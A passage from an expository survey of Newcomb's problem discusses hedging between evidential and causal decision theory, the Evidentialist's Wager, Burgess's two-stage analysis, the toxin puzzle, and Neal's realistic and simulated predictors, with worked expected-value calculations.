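One-boxing is worth 2 either way, so the causal hedger one-boxes and the evidential hedger two-boxes. The evidential hedger can expect to save fewer lives, so MacAskill concludes that hedging should be causal. Since it would be odd to hedge causally but accept EDT, he takes this as some evidence for CDT. That last step is weak, because the example shows only that evidential hedging can do badly if the agent has very unusual beliefs, and an evidentialist who doesn't hedge avoids the problem entirely.

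### The evidentialist's wager

MacAskill later helped to write a paper in which hedging works in EDT's favour. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, consider an altruist who faces a moral version of Newcomb's problem. The transparent box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. The opaque box holds ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor forecast one-boxing, and none otherwise. Counting lives saved:

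EEU(one-boxing) − EEU(two-boxing) = 9.9 − 1.1 = 8.8

CEU(two-boxing) − CEU(one-boxing) = 1

An agent with only 1% credence in EDT should two-box, because 0.01 × 8.8 is less than 0.99 × 1. The advantage EDT assigns to one-boxing would have to be more than 11.25 times as large for the agent to one-box.

But the universe is probably very big and may contain many other agents who think about such problems similarly. If so, one-boxing is evidence that they will one-box too, and that more people will be saved elsewhere. Suppose it raises each of N other agents' probability of one-boxing by one percentage point. Each of them adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to EDT's lead. CDT's lead stays at 1, since the agent's choice doesn't cause anyone else's.

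| Correlated agents (N) | EDT's lead for one-boxing, in lives | Credence in EDT needed to one-box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 | 10.2% |
| 1,025 | 99 | 1% |
| 1 million | about 88,000 | 0.0011% |
| 1 billion | about 88 million | 0.0000011% |

MacAskill and colleagues think the true number is likely to be large, citing an estimate that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives. They conclude that altruists should typically act as EDT recommends, even if they think CDT is much more likely to be true. This is compatible with MacAskill's earlier arguments for a low credence in EDT, because the wager is meant to work even when that credence is low.

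The agent must be altruistic, because a selfish agent doesn't care how many doses strangers find, so correlations with strangers don't raise the stakes. Other people must also face similar problems and tend to choose as the agent does. Some might instead be anti-correlated, tending to one-box when the agent two-boxes. If they exactly balanced the others, their effects would cancel out, but MacAskill and colleagues think an exact balance would be a remarkable coincidence. If anti-correlated agents were in the majority, EDT would recommend two-boxing, and the high stakes would still lead the hedger to follow EDT. The general conclusion therefore survives, but the recommended act depends on a correlation that nobody has measured.

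An infinite universe would contain infinitely many exact copies of the agent, so the total value would be infinite whatever the agent does. The wager can still work if one compares the acts within ever larger regions around the agent. The advantage of the act EDT recommends, as EDT calculates it, then grows without limit, so any credence in EDT above zero is enough to favor that act. But this method conflicts with the plausible principle that one world is better than another if everyone is at least as well off in it and someone is better off.

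### Should an uncertain agent hedge?

MacAskill's 2016 paper motivates hedging only briefly, but MacAskill and colleagues do more to defend it. In one of their examples, the first box holds $980,000 and the predictor is 99% reliable, so EDT is indifferent between the two acts while CDT favours two-boxing by $980,000. An agent who is 90% confident in EDT seems to have nothing to lose by two-boxing. In another example, a $5 book from the year 10,000 explains which decision theory is correct and what to do in the cure problem. EDT implies that buying the book and then one-boxing is worse than just one-boxing, and CDT implies the same about two-boxing. Yet it seems reckless not to buy the book when lives are at stake.

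These cases suggest that uncertainty about decision theory should matter in some way, but they don't establish that an agent should multiply credences by expected utilities.

The evidence from switching is weaker still. MacAskill and colleagues mention their own study, in which people one-boxed more often when the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT, but they give no figures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the discussion site LessWrong, offered a different explanation in a comment on MacAskill's 2013 post *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*. He thinks people take the second wish because they can't fully imagine being certain that the predictor is perfect.

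The numbers support him. If the predictor has even a one in two trillion chance of being wrong, EDT no longer favours giving up a wish in exchange for a stick of gum. MacAskill replies that his judgements would stay the same if the gum were replaced by the lives of ten thousand children. That removes the need for such absurd certainty, but small doubts, which many people could have without noticing, can still change what each theory favours. EDT favours taking the second wish if the predictor's error rate is above about 0.5%. In the reverse case, CDT favours leaving the ten thousand lives behind if there is more than a 1% chance that the choice determines what is in the opaque box.

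### Common scales and tiny credences

Hedging requires a common scale for the two theories. Finding one is a serious problem for people torn between moral theories, because a utilitarian and a believer in absolute rights may have no shared unit of wrongness. MacAskill and colleagues argue that finding one is much easier for EDT and CDT. Both theories take a person's utilities as given and average them using different probabilities, so a life saved can count equally under both.

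To answer the suspicion that this scale is biased towards EDT, they describe an altruist whose evil twin faces the same choice with half the money and gives the winnings to an "anti-charity", which cancels out donations dollar for dollar. The altruist's first box holds $10,000 and the opaque box holds $20,000 or nothing. The twin reduces one-boxing's advantage under EDT from $9,600 to $4,800, but two-boxing's advantage under CDT stays at $10,000. So correlations can also lower the stakes for EDT, though in this example the stakes were slightly higher for CDT even without the twin.

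A shared unit for outcomes doesn't prove that a theory should have more influence when the act it recommends leads by a larger margin. One could instead rescale the theories so that the gap between the best and worst act is the same size under each. With only two acts, the agent would then always follow the theory they found more probable, whatever the stakes, so the wager would fail.

With a billion correlated agents, a credence in EDT of about one in 90 million is enough for the wager to favor following EDT. Yudkowsky compared hedging to Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it dominates the calculation. MacAskill answered that this problem arises generally when people act under uncertainty about norms, and that anyone who solves it by limiting how much value can count should apply the same limit when hedging. But such a limit could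 also stop the wager from favoring EDT. MacAskill and colleagues state their principle for credences that "aren't very different", but the formula doesn't include that restriction.

### Doubts about the hedging rule

Someone who is unsure about EDT and CDT should presumably be unsure about hedging too. Under one alternative, My Favourite Theory, agents follow whichever theory they find most probable. An agent who is unsure whether to hedge or to use My Favourite Theory needs a further rule for handling that uncertainty, and could doubt that rule as well.

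Nozick noticed the problem in a footnote to his lectures, where he wrote that if the weights represent confidence, any other principle in which the agent has some confidence should apparently be weighted too. The weights in his final view don't measure doubt, so it avoids the regress in this form, which is one advantage it has over MacAskill's view.

In a *Noûs* paper on this regress, Andrew Sepielli suspected that each step up would rule out at least one of the remaining acts, but he didn't prove it. MacAskill gives an example in which this doesn't happen. An agent has a credence of 18/23 in a risk-neutral rule for hedging and 5/23 in a risk-averse rule that averages the square roots of the values. The risk-neutral rule favours act A by 1, and the risk-averse rule favours act B by 4. If the agent applies the risk-neutral rule to this disagreement, B wins by 20/23 to 18/23. If they apply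 the risk-averse rule, A wins by 18/23 to 10/23. The second gap is four times the first, so after rescaling the agent faces the same problem with A and B swapped, and the recommendation flips at every level.

MacAskill accepts that there is no fact about which act is most rational in such a case. He expects these cases to be rare, since an agent's rules will usually agree at some level. He also argues that the regress objection, if sound, would count against EDT and CDT too. If it is arbitrary to consider doubts about decision theories but not doubts about hedging, it is equally arbitrary to consider doubts about the facts but not doubts about decision theories, as EDT and CDT do.

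The flipping depends on rescaling the values at each level. On a fixed scale, the disagreement shrinks at every step if each rule picks a value strictly between the highest and lowest it is given. Under some further conditions, the values converge to a single point. My Favourite Theory doesn't meet the requirement, because it adopts one theory's value. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge and assume that somebody will solve it.

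### Accepting both arguments without weights

Some philosophers, including Graham Priest in a 2002 paper, deny that Newcomb's problem has a single right answer. Adam Bales avoids choosing sides in a different way in *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism* (2018). He argues that the meaning of "rationally permissible" is indeterminate, and that EDT and CDT are two ways of making it precise. Many ordinary words are indeterminate in this way. For example, there are several reasonable places to draw the line between bald and not bald, and nothing about the word "bald" settles which is correct.

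On this view, one-boxing in the standard problem is permissible in one precise sense and impermissible in another. Further argument won't reveal which sense is the real one, so the agent has no unknown fact to hedge against and no weights to justify. But changing the sum in the first box from $1,000 to $1 doesn't change what either theory recommends, so the indeterminacy alone doesn't explain why people switch.

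Bales's view differs from both Nozick's and MacAskill's on the four-box problem. Taking the wish and leaving the gum is wrong under both EDT and CDT. If those are the only two ways to make "permissible" precise, this cautious act is definitely impermissible, although it risks no more than a stick of gum.

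## Burgess's two stages and other answers that depend on the situation

Nozick applies a weighted mix of principles to a fixed version of Newcomb's problem. Other writers vary the details, such as how the predictor works or when the agent starts thinking about the choice, and argue that the right answer depends on them. Most of these writers don't need weights, because they apply the same principle to every version.

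Simon Burgess, in *The Newcomb problem* (2004), treats Newcomb's problem as a common-cause problem. An earlier condition, such as the state of the agent's brain, produces both the choice and the prediction, so they match though neither causes the other. Burgess divides the story into two stages. During the first, which lasts until the predictor has gathered its information, the agent should commit to one-boxing. In the second, it is too late to influence the prediction, and the evidence supports two-boxing.

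### A scan at noon and a choice at one o'clock

Suppose Maya learns the rules at 11:00. The predictor scans her brain at noon, and at 12:30 it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. Maya chooses at 1:00. If she is committed to one-boxing when the predictor scans her, there is a 99% chance that it will forecast one-boxing. Otherwise the chance is 1%.

At 11:00, committing to one box and keeping the commitment has a CEU of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both boxes without committing. CDT therefore recommends the commitment, just as it recommended Nozick's EEU-pill before the prediction. After noon, nothing she does can change the scan, so two-boxing is better by $1,000.

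Burgess supports the second-stage verdict by distinguishing the evidence Maya has while deliberating from the evidence she would have after choosing. If she took only the opaque box, she would then have good evidence that it was full, and her expected outcome would be $990,000. But at 12:45 she hasn't taken it yet, so this evidence is only hypothetical. Burgess thinks she should use the evidence she actually has. That includes any evidence about which way she is leaning, as the table shows for a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

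| Maya's confidence that she will one-box | Chance that the million is there | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.2% | $892,000 | $893,000 |
| 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 10% | 10.8% | $108,000 | $109,000 |

Two-boxing leads by $1,000 in every row, as it does under CEU. Burgess concludes that dominance and the evidence agree.

A follower of EDT can reply that Maya doesn't need to wait for the evidence. At 12:45 she already believes that the box is very probably full if she takes only that one, and according to EDT she should compare acts using such conditional beliefs. Burgess's distinction shows where the two sides differ, but it gives someone who accepts EDT little reason to change their mind.

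### The toxin puzzle

Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares the first stage to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983). A billionaire offers someone $1 million if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire pays in the morning, and the person keeps the money whether or not they then drink. So they have an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it.

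Burgess finds the same pattern in Newcomb's problem. At 11:00 Maya has a reason worth $979,000 to intend to one-box, but at 1:00 she has no reason to one-box.

It isn't obvious that Maya can form the intention. If she accepts Burgess's analysis, she knows at 11:00 that she will have no reason to leave the $1,000 behind, so she should expect to take it. Kavka thought this was why a rational person couldn't intend to drink the toxin. Burgess's principle explains why the intention is valuable, but not how someone could sincerely have it while expecting to abandon it.

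Maya could get around this by promising a friend $5,000 if she takes both boxes. Two-boxing would then leave her $4,000 worse off, so she could easily intend to one-box. But Kavka rules out such side arrangements, and in Newcomb's problem they would remove the dominance argument. Maya might instead be someone who sticks to her resolutions without recalculating. She would then probably leave with the million, but Burgess says that two-boxing has the better expected outcome whatever evidence the agent has while deliberating. By that standard, keeping the commitment costs her $1,000.

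Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, reads Burgess as advising people to trick the predictor by committing to one box and then switching. He objects that a reliable predictor would foresee this, and a simple calculation supports his objection. If half of all players one-box and the predictor is right 99% of the time, only 1% of the players whose opaque box contains the million will take both boxes. Anyone who plans to switch should therefore expect the scan to detect the plan. But the objection doesn't apply to someone who commits at 11:00 and does one-box at 1:00, since that person isn't tricking the predictor.

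Slezak also thinks that the only relevant brain state is the decision itself, which comes too late to cause the prediction. He concludes that the story has no sensible causal structure and that there is no right choice, much as an Escher staircase has no top step. This conclusion seems hasty, because a predictor can be accurate without scanning the decision itself, as long as the state it scans usually leads to that decision.

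A more serious limitation is that the standard problem begins after the prediction. Someone who first hears of the boxes at 12:45 can use only Burgess's second-stage advice, which is the usual CDT answer. His advice to commit addresses a different question, but that question is a practical one for anyone who has heard of Newcomb's problem and hasn't yet met a predictor.

### One decision or two?

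Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, accept the common cause but reject the division into stages. They think a decision is a single process that runs from the predictor's interview to the final act. The predictor's success is no accident, so the predictor must be picking up signs of how this process will end. A rational person's beliefs, desires and choices also fit together over time. A person therefore gets the million by being disposed to one-box and following through.

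Viger and colleagues compare this to a golf swing. The follow-through can't affect the ball's flight, because the ball has already left. Yet an injured golfer who plans to relax the moment she hits the ball will keep hitting bad shots, because the plan changes the earlier part of her swing. Similarly, a player might convince herself that she will one-box, reason that the predictor must have been convinced too, and grab both boxes at the last minute. They say that this change of heart would have been predictable, so the opaque box would be empty.

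Two-boxers say that someone who one-boxed and won $1,000,000 would have won $1,001,000 by taking both. Viger and colleagues deny this, arguing that to have chosen differently, she would have had to be different earlier, and the predictor would have noticed. They make an exception for a friend who steps in at the last minute for a player who has fallen ill, who should take both boxes because nobody predicted the friend's choice.

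In *When to take one box, when to take two*, the statistician Radford Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. That is true, but a genuine change of mind can still be predictable, so his objection doesn't show that the predictor would miss it.

The golf analogy has a different problem. Once the ball is in the air, relaxing would spare the golfer's shoulder without harming the shot. The shot suffers if she planned beforehand to relax. Similarly, Viger and colleagues accept that the final choice doesn't cause the million to be there, so it is hard to see what Maya would lose at 1:00 by taking the extra $1,000. Their argument is a good reason for becoming a reliable one-boxer before the interview, which Burgess already recommends.

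### Doubts about influence and the order of moves

For Schmidtz and Wright, the answer depends on what the agent knows about causes. They would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no effect on what was in the opaque box, but only the opaque box if they couldn't rule out an effect.

Schmidtz and Wright draw a parallel with a case like the Smoking Lesion, except that nobody knows whether smoking causes cancer or a gene causes both. Someone who doesn't know which explanation is right has good reason not to smoke, because the possible loss is far larger than the pleasure. They suggest that a rational gambler might want the chance of harm to be below, say, one in a thousand before smoking. The threshold in Newcomb's problem is similar. With their 90% reliable predictor, a follower of CDT should one-box if there is more than about a one in 800 chance that the choice influences the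 prediction as strongly as the record suggests.

Schmidtz and Wright would even try to create this doubt. Before the prediction, they would insist that the opaque box stand on a distant stage, over a magician's trapdoor. The predictor would know that they one-box when they have this doubt, and would put the million in.

They also say that they would take both boxes if the opaque one became transparent, and that the only thing to change would be their confidence that the choice has no influence. But they would also see whether the million was there, and this could lead a follower of EDT to switch to two boxes without ever having had doubts about causation. The example therefore doesn't show that one-boxers are worried about hidden influence. And an agent with such worries doubts something that the original problem states as a fact.

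Weber's *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox* (2016) treats the problem as a game between the agent and a superior being. The answer depends on the agent's confidence in the being, measured by the probability the agent assigns to the order of moves. A risk-neutral agent one-boxes if this confidence is above a threshold and two-boxes if it is below. For agents with other attitudes to risk, there are generally two thresholds.

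A calculation separate from Weber's analysis of the game suggests how low such a threshold could be. Let m be the probability that the being fills the box after seeing the choice. Compared with two-boxing, one-boxing gains $999,000 if the being moves second and loses $1,000 if it moves first, so one-boxing is better whenever m is above 0.1%. In the original problem, the agent knows that m is zero.

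Benford and David Wolpert think the story mixes up two games. In the first, the predictor fixes how likely each forecast is given each choice, and the agent, whom they call Fearful, fixes only how likely each choice is, so Fearful should one-box. In the second, the predictor fixes how likely each forecast is, and the choice made by the agent, called Realist, is statistically independent of the forecast, so Realist should two-box.

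An agent can't play both games at once. Suppose an agent two-boxes with a probability of 75% and the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever act the agent chooses. The agent then two-boxes in about 96% of cases when the predictor forecast two-boxing, but in only 25% when it forecast one-boxing. The choice isn't independent of the forecast, so this can't be Realist's game. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question isn't properly posed until it specifies which game is being played.

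Neal replies that Realist's game leaves out the predictor's skill, the defining feature of the problem. He is right that two-boxers don't need to assume that the choice and the forecast are statistically independent. They only need to assume that the choice doesn't cause the forecast, and a common cause can still make the two strongly correlated. Their argument is therefore consistent with the predictor's record.

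### Neal's realistic predictor

Neal tries to preserve that story while explaining how the predictor works. He notes that EDT and CDT disagree once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so it doesn't need extraordinary powers. It could sort people into groups and use data on how often each group one-boxes.

In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger group. Its forecasts are then correct for about 77% of one-boxers and about 77% of two-boxers.

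To collect the data, the predictor would first have to convince a sample of people that it could already predict them. Neal considers this difficult and unethical but possible. Some evidence suggests that moderate accuracy is achievable. After their 1992 experiment, Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule, based on participants' earlier answers, that would have identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks this probably overstates the rule's accuracy, because Shafir and Tversky chose it using the same 40 people.

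The agent must also lack certain information. Someone who knew that they were in the larger group, and how the predictor treated it, would put the chance of a million at 13.9% whatever they chose, so EDT and CDT would both recommend taking two boxes. Private knowledge can weaken the link between choice and prediction. In one of Neal's calculations for a predictor with 70% accuracy, someone with a trait that only 20% of people share should give the prediction about a 56% chance of being right, which is still high enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing.

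Neal thinks people should take both boxes when the predictor works like this. The average winnings in his 77% example help to show why.

| | Smaller group | Larger group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | $1,000,000 | $139,000 | about $770,000 |
| Two-boxers | $1,001,000 | $140,000 | about $231,000 |

One-boxers do far better overall, but only because most of them are in the group that always gets the million. Within each group, two-boxers get $1,000 more, and taking one box doesn't move an agent into the luckier group.

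Neal argues for the same conclusion with an impersonal version of the problem. The predictor makes the same forecast for everyone in a population, based on what the majority would do. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%. Someone who initially thinks these equally likely and considers themselves typical should treat their own choice as 80% reliable evidence of the majority's. EDT then assigns one-boxing an expected value of $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. Yet everyone in the population finds the same amount in the opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

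This weakens the argument that one-boxers must be right because they end up rich, although a determined follower of EDT could still one-box in both versions. Neal's realistic case is a fair test of the original problem because EDT and CDT still conflict and the contents of the box are still fixed. But it lacks the near-perfect accuracy that many people find persuasive.

### Neal's simulated chooser

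Neal argues that near-perfect accuracy, such as 99.99%, would require the predictor to simulate the agent's thoughts in detail. He assumes that such a simulation would be conscious, so someone thinking about the boxes could not tell whether they were the real person or the simulation.

If they are the real person, one-boxing loses $1,000. If they are the simulation, it causes the predictor to put $1 million in the real person's box. With an even chance of being either:

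CEU(one-boxing) − CEU(two-boxing) = 0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

So CDT recommends one-boxing, by a margin that doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy. EDT also recommends one-boxing, by a margin of $999,000 multiplied by the accuracy. When accuracy is nearly perfect, EDT's margin is almost twice CDT's because EDT also counts what the choice indicates about the other copy.

The calculation assumes that the simulated person wants the real one to get the money. If the simulated person doesn't care, EDT and CDT disagree again. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, since the person is never sure which of the two they are.

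If the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority, the best strategy is to randomise, one-boxing with a probability of about 99.983%. This works because a single two-boxing simulation doesn't change the majority, and the real person occasionally two-boxes and gets an extra $1,000. The expected gain over always one-boxing is eight cents.

Neal doubts that anyone could simulate every human accurately enough, because small errors could change some people's decisions. An artificial intelligence on an ordinary computer would be much easier to copy, but he sets that case aside because the standard problem is about humans. He also concedes that the simulation case may break the rules of Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers argue that the money is already in place, but someone who might be the simulation doesn't know whether the predictor has filled the box yet. CDT recommends one-boxing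 in this case because the choice may cause the predictor to put the million in the box.

### Do changed facts explain the switching?

Most of these changes of fact don't explain why people might switch when the sum in the transparent box changes. The table shows what CDT recommends in several of the situations, using the 99% predictor where accuracy matters.

| Situation | $1 | $1,000 | $900,000 |
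|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | commit to one box | commit to one box | commit to one box |
| After the scan | two boxes | two boxes | two boxes |
| Even chance of being a simulation | one box | one box | one box |
| 1% chance that the choice influences the prediction | one box | one box | two boxes |

Only the last agent switches. An agent who sees a 1% chance that the being moves second would behave similarly, switching at $10,000. But these agents don't fully believe the story they have been told. If someone does believe it and still switches, something else must explain the switch, such as Nozick's weights or MacAskill's uncertainty about decision theory.
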